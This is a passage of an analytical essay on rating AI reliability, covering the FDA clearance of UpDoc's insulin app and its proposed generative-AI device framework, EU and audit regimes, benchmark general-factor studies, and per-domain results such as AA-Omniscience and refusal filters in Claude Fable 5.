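The letter grade that intelligence officers give a source is a precedent for a general rating, since it covers the source's whole record without dividing it by topic. But officers also use a number grade for each report, which depends largely on whether other sources confirm the report. Someone asking an assistant about a rash may have no other source to check. A new version of a model should arguably also start at F, the grade for a source whose reliability can't yet be judged, however good its predecessor's record was.

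People struggle to grade a source and its report separately. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. A good opinion of the source seems to raise the grade of the report.

News ratings are the closest precedent because they often give each outlet one score. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, scores each site out of 100 using nine criteria, such as whether it publishes false content and whether it corrects its errors. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, a site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable.

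Different raters of news sites agree fairly well. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 websites. The correlations between sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers filled in missing ratings statistically, a single dimension accounted for 68% of the variation. Experts using different criteria evidently notice much the same differences between outlets, though they may also share the same biases.

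Raters of news outlets agree less about which outlets should pass than about how to rank them. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the *Chicago Tribune* scored 0.92 from NewsGuard and 0.58 from a group of professional fact-checkers. With a pass mark of 0.60, only NewsGuard would rate it reliable. A general certificate for AI systems could have the same problem even if every assessor ranked the systems in much the same order.

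Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that a single score for an outlet treats all its content as equal in quality, which it rarely if ever is. They accept some loss of precision because checking every article would take too much time and money. That is reasonable for research such as *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, which used these ratings to study posts linking to news sites on seven social media platforms. Across many posts, an outlet's unusually good and bad articles may roughly balance out, but that doesn't help a reader with one article or a patient with one answer about a dose.

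## The case for approving a stated use

Whether a wrong answer about a dose hurts anyone depends partly on who asked. Neither a general rating nor a score for dosing questions reflects this. Medical regulators take it into account by approving a product for an *intended use*, which is a particular purpose, group of users and set of conditions.

Suppose an assistant answers 98% of insulin-dosing questions correctly, whoever asks them, so it gives twenty wrong answers per thousand questions. Hospital nurses who catch nine in ten of these errors would miss two, while patients at home who catch one in ten would miss eighteen. The question type and the assistant's accuracy are the same in both settings, but patients would act on nine times as many wrong doses. A regulator could reasonably approve the assistant for hospital nurses and refuse it for home use.

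An assessor could try to fix this by splitting the question type, with one standard for nurses' dosing questions and a stricter one for patients'. But once the standards also specify the patient's age, the diagnosis and whether a doctor is supervising, they more or less describe an intended use. A single intended use can also involve many types of question. In one conversation, a patient managing insulin may report a meal, describe a dizzy spell and ask why the dose went up.

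### What the FDA cleared for UpDoc

On 25 June 2026 the Californian company UpDoc (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its diabetes app. UpDoc called it the first medical-device software to use patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* dates the FDA's clearance letter to 23 December 2025, six months earlier. The terms of the clearance are in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

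| | Within the clearance | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with type 2 diabetes | Children, and anyone with type 1 diabetes |
| Access | By prescription | Over the counter |
| Treatment plan | Set by a trained healthcare provider | Devised by the software |
| Purpose | Insulin instructions that follow the plan | General medical advice |

A clinician enters the plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app replies with instructions based on the plan. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model handles the conversation.

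So the FDA did not approve a language model to decide how much insulin anyone should take. In its summary, the FDA refers only to a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model. That may help explain why MedTech Dive, a trade news site, has reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, a report that is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's claim.

The evidence behind the clearance is thinner than a patient might expect. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That device was d-Nav, an insulin system whose application number dates from 2018, years before ChatGPT. The FDA found that the two had the same purpose, users and settings. It marked both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". It relied on usability studies with patients and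 clinicians, and on software documents that included tests of the situations UpDoc expected.

The published summary contains no error rate for the conversation. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the app records 150, the fixed algorithm will calculate a dose for a reading of 150. UpDoc may well have tested for this, and the FDA may have seen the results, but a clinic can't use the summary to compare UpDoc with a rival. The clearance specifies very precisely who may use the app and for what, but it doesn't include the accuracy figure that a certificate by question type would supply.

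Limiting an approval to a stated use does little good if advertising obscures the limit. UpDoc's announcement describes a platform that adjusts medications, helps with lab orders and coordinates with care teams. The FDA's indications cover only the insulin instructions. Some of the other functions may not need clearance, but a hospital manager who reads "FDA-cleared clinical AI platform" could easily assume that the FDA had reviewed all of them.

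Assessors of AI systems might also copy how the FDA handled updates. It authorised a list of changes in advance, along with the tests that UpDoc must run for each. Without such a list, a certificate for one named version would lapse whenever the company added a language. UpDoc may change the maximum configurable dose, add Spanish or Mandarin, and take readings from new sources, but the published list does not include replacing the language model. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly.

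### Keeping a chatbot to its purpose

UpDoc kept its intended use narrow by giving the language model very little to decide. Other developers want their models to do more, and the FDA is still working out how to regulate those models. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. The agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to act on the paper's ideas.

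One difficulty is confining a product to its intended use. As Crowell & Moring explain in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), generative AI medical devices may accept open-ended questions, perform several subtasks, and behave differently after a change to the model, its prompts or its guardrails. A conversation can also change purpose partway through. A patient might begin by asking what a glucose reading means and, ten messages later, receive advice to skip the evening's insulin. The FDA is therefore considering how to assess risk over whole, realistic conversations. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* from Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, raises a similar concern that AI systems may show abilities their makers have not validated and so invite unintended use.

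The FDA proposes judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient how to adjust background insulin is high risk, though both only give information. If the software acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less of an instruction.

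The FDA is also considering whether the same function is riskier for some users than for others. Patients may be less able than professionals to spot a wrong answer, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. If a GP and a cardiologist asked the same question about a heart drug, perhaps only the cardiologist would notice a wrong answer.

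The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), written on behalf of businesses including device makers and AI developers, opposes treating every patient-facing function as riskier. The Chamber says a tool that collects information for a patient's next appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That seems right. In the insulin example, patients at home were at greater risk because nobody caught the errors before the patients acted on them. Having a doctor review the answers first would remove much of the difference.

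The Chamber also worries that sharp boundaries on the FDA's grid would lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. Certifying by question type would create the same temptation. A developer whose system failed on "treatment advice" might relabel its answers "health education".

### A board exam for software

Once a regulator has settled on an intended use, it still needs evidence that the product is good enough for that use. An open-ended device can receive more inputs than anyone could test. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares this to medical students, who qualify without having met every case they will see in practice. Sampling test questions from the operational profile, the mix of questions the device will receive in use, would solve much of the problem, but nobody knows that profile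 for certain before launch.

The FDA's idea is to examine devices somewhat as doctors are examined. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks, then confirm that it works in clinical conditions. To do this, they might run it on past patients' data, or alongside real care without affecting that care. Riskier devices might need a prospective study, perhaps a randomised trial.

The benchmarks would have ten elements, and the developer would use those relevant to the device's purpose and risk. Some elements resemble question types, such as calculating doses adjusted for weight and kidney function. Others are closer to habits that may appear across subjects, such as showing false confidence or letting a persistent user push the device outside its scope. Refusing too many legitimate questions would also count as a failure. Approving a stated use therefore still requires a choice between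 broad and narrow measurement, because the FDA must decide how far success on one task in the exam is evidence of success on another.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thinks the FDA is leaning towards too broad an approach. It objects to claims of generalised "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions, with a record of where the system performs reliably and where it doesn't. Its examples include gathering patient information and recognising when a case needs urgent attention, both of which are also among the FDA's elements. The two positions may be closer than they sound, especially since the FDA would choose the elements to suit the intended use. They differ mainly over whether a passing score on a skill supports any conclusion about untested tasks. The Chamber's caution about this is sensible, at least until someone shows that the scores predict performance on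 those tasks.

The pass mark is also unsettled. The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician, and asks whether these should be generalists or specialists. The median clinician is an attractive standard because patients already accept care from such people. But if the comparison uses one average, good results on routine cases could hide bad ones on emergencies, as with any general rating.

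### Checking after the launch

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a study before launch measures one version on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything.

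The first half of that argument is good. Monitoring would show what people actually ask, which no benchmark can, and whether an update had made the answers worse. The second half gives companies a strong reason to want the change, but it is less reassuring for patients who use the device before monitoring finds a problem. Their protection would depend on how quickly a company could detect the problem and withdraw the product.

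The FDA might not make this exchange. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency's device centre has suggested similar ones before but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also thinks the ideas for monitoring may need new legal powers, whereas the proposals for testing before launch appear to fit existing procedures.

Comments closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, counts more than 500 and describes the advice as widely varied. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that their makers are best equipped to evaluate them. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports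 that the FDA was still planning its policy in early November. The policy may take a while. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### A file on the foundation model

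Many medical products run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built and that many products can share. The FDA is considering a voluntary file on each of these models. The model's developer would give the agency information in confidence, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA envisions a file with items such as the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, benchmark results for different patient groups, and a commitment to give notice of updates.

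The file would not authorise the model for any use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials explains in *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This is because the FDA would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone", a principle quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

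Two companies can build on the same model but give it different instructions, reference documents and limits, so that one product answers a dosing question well and the other badly. A certificate for the underlying model, even one limited to dosing questions, might be inaccurate for both products.

The file would still save work, because fifty device makers wouldn't each have to investigate the same training data. But nobody has to submit one, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The file is also confidential, so it would help the regulator, but clinics and patients couldn't read it.

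### Models and uses in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for "systemic" risks, try to reduce those risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a model to answer a minimum share of questions correctly.

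The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to uses such as screening job applications or assessing creditworthiness. Providers must ensure that these systems are appropriately accurate and state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions. The Act therefore requires an accuracy figure when a system has a definite use, and such a figure is meaningful only when that use is known.

Under the Act, the provider defines a system's intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool takes on the provider's duties. A provider might try to avoid those duties by offering an assistant for "everyday tasks" and never mentioning recruitment. Under the European Commission's 2026 guidance, however, a system offered for general purposes may count as covering high-risk ones. The guidance does not bind the courts, so a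 provider could still contest it.

Wang, Selbst, Barocas and Venkatasubramanian argue that general-purpose AI is a poor target for regulation. Zhao's point that reliability depends on the user supports them on answer quality, because a regulator assessing a general-purpose model has no particular user in mind. Their argument is weaker for dangers that exist whatever use the developer has stated, such as the risk that a model could be stolen or could help someone build a weapon. A regulator can sensibly keep rules for models to address those dangers and judge answer quality separately for each use.

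### Certificates for companies

Some certificates that AI companies advertise cover how the company manages AI, not a particular model or use. One example is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. To obtain it, a company shows an auditor that it has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems, has procedures for testing them and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for checking medical answers without finding out whether 70% or 99% of them are right.

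The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, will bring in another kind of auditor. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors should be in place first. Internal controls again concern how a company runs itself, and the announced terms do not commit the auditors to measuring how often an assistant's answers are correct.

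Such audits may still be worth having, because a company with poor controls might test one version of a model and release another, which would make its published scores useless. But neither kind of audit is evidence that a model gives good answers. Buyers could understandably think otherwise, since "certified" and "independently audited" both sound like statements about the product.

### Questions outside any approved use

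The trouble with approving stated uses is that people don't keep to them. Someone who asks a general assistant about insulin has no prescription for the assistant and no clinician's plan for using it, and perhaps no regulator has reviewed it for that purpose. If most medical questions go to general assistants, even a perfect system of approvals would cover only a small part of the advice people receive.

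Medicine has long faced a similar problem. Doctors often prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, and the approvals remain useful because they show where the regulator has examined the evidence. But doctors have training and can look up the evidence for an unapproved use. Someone asking an AI system about insulin usually has neither the training nor the evidence, and may not know that approved uses exist.

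A narrow product can enforce its own limits to some extent. An insulin app can decline questions about chest pain or tell the user to call an ambulance, and the FDA's proposed benchmarks would test whether it does. A general assistant can't restrict itself this way and remain general. Its developer could exclude medical advice in the terms of use, but if the assistant still answers every medical question, the exclusion has about as little effect as telling users to talk to their doctor.

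Regulators could go further and treat every foreseeable use of a general assistant as intended. In theory, that would close the gap. But a developer whose assistant covered twenty subjects, three groups of users and two settings would need 120 approvals. Many developers would probably respond by making their assistants refuse whole subjects. Some users would be safer, but others who had no doctor to ask would lose answers that were usually right.

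For general assistants, then, approving stated uses can't replace measuring reliability, whether by question type or overall, but it can draw on those measurements. In the insulin example, the number of wrong doses that got through depended on how often the assistant was wrong and how often its users caught the error. An assessor could measure the assistant's error rate once and publish it by question type. Anyone seeking approval for use on wards or in homes could start from that rate and study how often their own users catch errors. They would still have to check the published rate on the finished product, using questions worded the way their users would ask them.

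## How far AI reliability varies between types of question

Measuring an assistant's error rate for each type of question is worthwhile only if the rates differ enough to matter. Some researchers compare many models across many benchmarks to see whether the same models do well on all of them. Others compare one model's results in different subjects. The findings can seem contradictory because, in studies of many models, a single number repeatedly accounts for most of the differences between them, while results by subject show wide gaps, with different models leading in different subjects.

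### The same models tend to do well everywhere

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Epoch AI calculated it for pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common, and the median was 0.73. For two benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, the median was 0.79. For two in different categories, such as a maths test and a coding test, it was 0.68. (Epoch's method note gives these last two figures the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

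If models' abilities in maths and coding were quite separate, results from two maths tests should agree much more closely than results from a maths test and a coding test. The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is small, which supports a general rating. But the four categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison gives little evidence about law or medicine.

Other researchers look for a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. A common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first component, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If ten tests measured ten unrelated abilities in a large group of models, the first component would capture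 only a little over 10% of the variation.

The first component usually captures far more. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that it captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, maths, coding and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to a single factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a figure of 79.4% for 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. Krakauer notes that the first component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation in tests of human intelligence.

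These results are not entirely independent, because Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu both took their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured only about half the variation, though that is still a lot for one number.

### Old models and new ones

As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, much of this agreement probably comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that its correlations have the same problem, since one benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. Krakauer's 19 models also range from Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, to the much stronger o1-preview and DeepSeek R1.

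Krakauer also analysed models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after that. The paper's title refers to this fall, but four models are too few to show whether the fall is real. Even if four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would capture around 60% of the variation on average, because so few points nearly always line up to some extent. The 64% is therefore compatible with either no general factor among the newest models or quite a strong one. Krakauer calls the results provisional for much the same reason.

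Zhu used more recent models, from a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard made on 6 July 2026. A model's release date alone accounted for about half the variation in scores on the main factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark score that a straight-line trend in release date could predict and repeated the analysis, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on 96 configurations. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or about twice as large.

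Model size raises a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor on another leaderboard is largely a proxy for how many parameters a model has. Zhu reports that in this thesis, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns adjusted for size.

So the general factor shrinks under these adjustments but probably doesn't disappear. A clinic choosing among this year's models can expect to learn something from a general rating, though less than a figure like 90% suggests.

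### What one index misses

Zhu ran two tests on the same data and got different answers. The first compared the factors in the data with those that random numbers would produce, and only one factor stood out. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking customer service, and they didn't form a factor of their own.

The second test compared how well two summaries of a model's results predicted its score on a hidden benchmark. Zhu hid one of the four work benchmarks and summarised each model's results on the other eleven as a plain average and as scores on three factors. Zhu then used a statistical method to estimate, from four-fifths of the models, how each summary related to the hidden benchmark, and to predict the hidden scores of the remaining fifth. Zhu repeated this with a different fifth each time until every model had a prediction, and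 ran the whole procedure for each of the four work benchmarks.

The plain average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors for 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. This improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, since mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The eight other benchmarks showed a similar improvement on average.

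But these results come from ridge regression, a linear method that adds up weighted inputs while keeping the weights small. The plain average did better with tree-based methods, which sort models into groups through a series of splits. Zhu trusts the linear results more because the tree-based methods made worse predictions overall. That is reasonable, but Zhu did not specify a method in the analysis plan, which fixed the hypotheses in advance. An advantage this small that depends on the method is weak evidence for either side of the argument over certificates.

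The error that remains under either summary seems more important. If models' scores on a medical test have a standard deviation of 15 points, an error of 0.47 standard deviations is about seven points, and using three factors instead of an average reduces it to about six and a half. A model with a predicted score of 88% could easily score 81%. If the pass mark were 85%, an assessor would still have to run the medical test, though the general rating could save the cost of testing models that are very unlikely to pass.

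Epoch AI also found a second component, which was only borderline significant. Doing well on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job in many steps, raised a model's score on this component, while doing well on some vision and maths benchmarks lowered it. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". This fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agentic coding.

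Epoch's essay describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, which rise together only because developers pay to improve each of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a general rating would carry over to an untested type of question far better in the deep world, because in the contingent world it would carry over only if the developer had worked on that type too. The essay counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world.

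Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from ones psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, the true figure could be quite different. Still, the result hints that a factor that dominates ten popular benchmarks may not predict results on a test unlike any of them.

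### Perfect correlation and a 30-point gap

Suppose three models take a law test and a medical test.

| | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 30% |
| Second model | 70% | 40% |
| Third model | 80% | 50% |

The three models' scores in law and medicine have a correlation of exactly 1, and a single component accounts for all the variation between the models, so the general factor is as strong as possible. Yet every model scores 30 points lower in medicine than in law. If the standard were 55% in each subject, all three would pass in law and fail in medicine.

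A correlation can't reveal such a gap because it ignores the average score on each test. Adding 20 points to every model's medical score would leave the correlation unchanged. The studies of many models and the results by subject can therefore both be right. If the general factor is strong, a buyer can use general ratings to choose the best model for medicine, but that model may still not be good enough.

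A gap between two subjects may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than a weakness in the models. An assessor could close the gap in the table by writing easier medical questions. To find out whether a model is unusually weak in a subject, the assessor can compare it with other models on the same questions. The models in the table average 70% in law and 40% in medicine, and each model's own scores are also 30 points apart, so none is unusually bad at medicine. A fourth model with 70% in law and 65% in medicine would be unusually good at medicine.

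A buyer choosing between models needs to know where each is better or worse than the others, while a patient needs to know how often the answers are wrong. A weakness is just as dangerous to the patient if every model has it. But the patient can use a model's raw score only if the test questions are about as hard as the patient's own.

Raw scores from different tests are weak evidence of how a model's reliability varies between fields, because the tests differ in difficulty, task and marking. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 88.56% on LegalBench and 88.52% on the medical test MedScribe. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists its successor at 55.29% on Legal Research Bench and 6.67% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. The three legal scores span more than 80 points, but that doesn't mean the newer model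 knows less law. For the same reason, the near-tie between LegalBench and MedScribe is not good evidence that Claude Fable 5 is equally reliable in law and medicine.

### Different leaders in different subjects

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, is better for comparing subjects because it uses one format throughout. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer. The models have no search tools and are instructed that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer.

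The main score is the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Here *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, and an abstention neither adds nor subtracts points. The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at the launch in November 2025.

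At launch, models from three developers led different domains. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and in science. A hospital that bought the overall leader would therefore not have got the best model for health questions. Weaker models' ranks also varied by domain. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science.

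The amount it would have lost is harder to estimate because Jackson and colleagues don't report the size of the leads. Domains average 1,000 questions each, so a model with Claude 4.1 Opus's overall results would have a margin of error of about five index points in one domain. If Grok 4 led in health by a point or two, a different set of 1,000 questions might have reversed that lead.

The domain results appear as a coloured chart with *normalised* scores, meaning that each domain is rescaled separately so that its best model is green and its worst is red. The chart is useful for comparing models within health, but it can't show how far one model's reliability differs between health and law. If a model scores 40 in law and 5 in health and leads in both, both squares will be green and the chart won't show the 35-point gap. A model with the same raw score in both domains could be green in one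 and orange in the other, depending on how its rivals did. Outsiders can't easily work out the missing scores, because the firm has published only 600 of the original questions, to stop developers training on the rest, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this is too few for reliable results by domain.

AA-Omniscience also shows that the ranking of models depends on what the tester counts. The table covers four models from the launch. The shares of wrong answers and all but the first index value are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

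| Model | Correct | Wrong | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions right as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, but it also got more than twice as many wrong, so its index is lower.

Current models do much better, but a different model still leads on each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version, from October 2026, left out questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis now lists 3,000. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the new name for the index) at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%,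 but it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would have been in the top three.

These figures imply that Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, must have answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, which answers more questions correctly, but someone who can't check would probably be safer with Carbon. This difference may matter more to a user than which model leads in law.

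The version 1.1 results by domain are again normalised, so they don't show how far any current model's reliability varies.

### Raw scores from small models

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports raw scores by domain, but only for nine small open models, the largest with 24 billion parameters. Its 1,080 questions cover five domains, including "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts. About a fifth are unanswerable because they concern invented people and records or leave out essential information. A model's reliability score is the share of all questions that it either answers correctly or, if they are unanswerable, abstains from answering.

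| Model | Overall | Commonsense | Trivia | Multi-hop | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 72% | 61% | 59% | 68% | 25% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 54% | 31% | 78% | 67% | 70% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 47% | 57% | 47% | 60% | 24% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral-Small score almost the same overall, but Qwen is 41 points better at commonsense questions and Mistral is 17 points better at trivia. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the reversal. Some of it may come from how the models word their answers, since the marking accepts only exact matches with a list of allowed answers. Even so, the reversal is a better argument for reporting by subject than any gap within one row of the table.

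The low scores in medicine are much less convincing. None of the nine models scored above 25%, which suggests that something about the medical questions caused the low scores. Qwen3-8B abstained from every unanswerable question in the test. If about a fifth of the medical questions were unanswerable, abstaining from those would have earned it about 20%, so it must have answered only about one in twenty of the others correctly. One sample question may help explain why. It asks which of "all the following" is not seen in an alcoholic's liver but, as printed in the paper, lists no options, so even a good doctor would fail it.

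The wording of the instructions also changed the results. Llama-3-8B scored 28% when told to give its best guess, 35% with the standard prompt, which allowed it to abstain, and 44% with a shorter version of the standard prompt. The low best-guess score is partly unavoidable, because a model that always guesses can't get credit for abstaining. But the standard and short prompts differed only in wording. With the short one, the model abstained on 73% of the unanswerable questions instead of 11%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 41% to 37%. The nine-point difference between these two prompts is three times the difference between the two best models.

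Current leading models may be less sensitive to wording. A model that abstains on this test may not be judging its own knowledge, since Meng and colleagues found that a simple program could usually pick out the unanswerable questions from their wording alone. The study shows that models with similar averages can have very different strengths, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how reliable any assistant is in medicine.

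### Refusals create gaps of their own

An AI company can also create a gap between subjects on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that screen each prompt for sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged prompts instead. Developers who connect their software directly to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they turn on the same fallback.

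Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 both ways, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vals also scored Fable 5.1 both ways, with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallback models.

| Model and test | Refused questions passed to another model | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
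| Fable 5, overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a computer's command line) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Fable 5.1, overall Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |

Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, dropped 38 points, taking it from second place to ninety-fourth, while its overall index moved by only about a fifth of a point. Fable 5.1's score barely changed on legal research but more than halved on SRE Bench, because other models had helped with 195 of the 262 tasks.

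Both GPQA scores are correct, but they apply to different products. A student using Anthropic's app would get about 93%, though the older model would supply many of the answers. A company that built a chemistry tutor on Fable 5 and left the fallback off would get 56%. A refusal is much less harmful than a wrong answer because the student knows to look elsewhere, so a certificate that counted refusals as wrong answers would make the tutor look more dangerous than it is.

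These gaps also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded the fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly in science, while Anthropic reported it in under 5% of sessions in ordinary use. GPQA Diamond has many advanced chemistry and biology questions, so it probably triggers the filters far more often than a pupil's homework would.

Developers can change the filters without releasing a new model. According to the revised system card that covers Fable 5, Anthropic changed the safeguard on AI-development requests, which now passes them to an Opus model. Evidence about a general factor could not have predicted that change, because it came from the company's decision about which questions its product should answer.

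## How finely to divide questions, from broad topics to single answers

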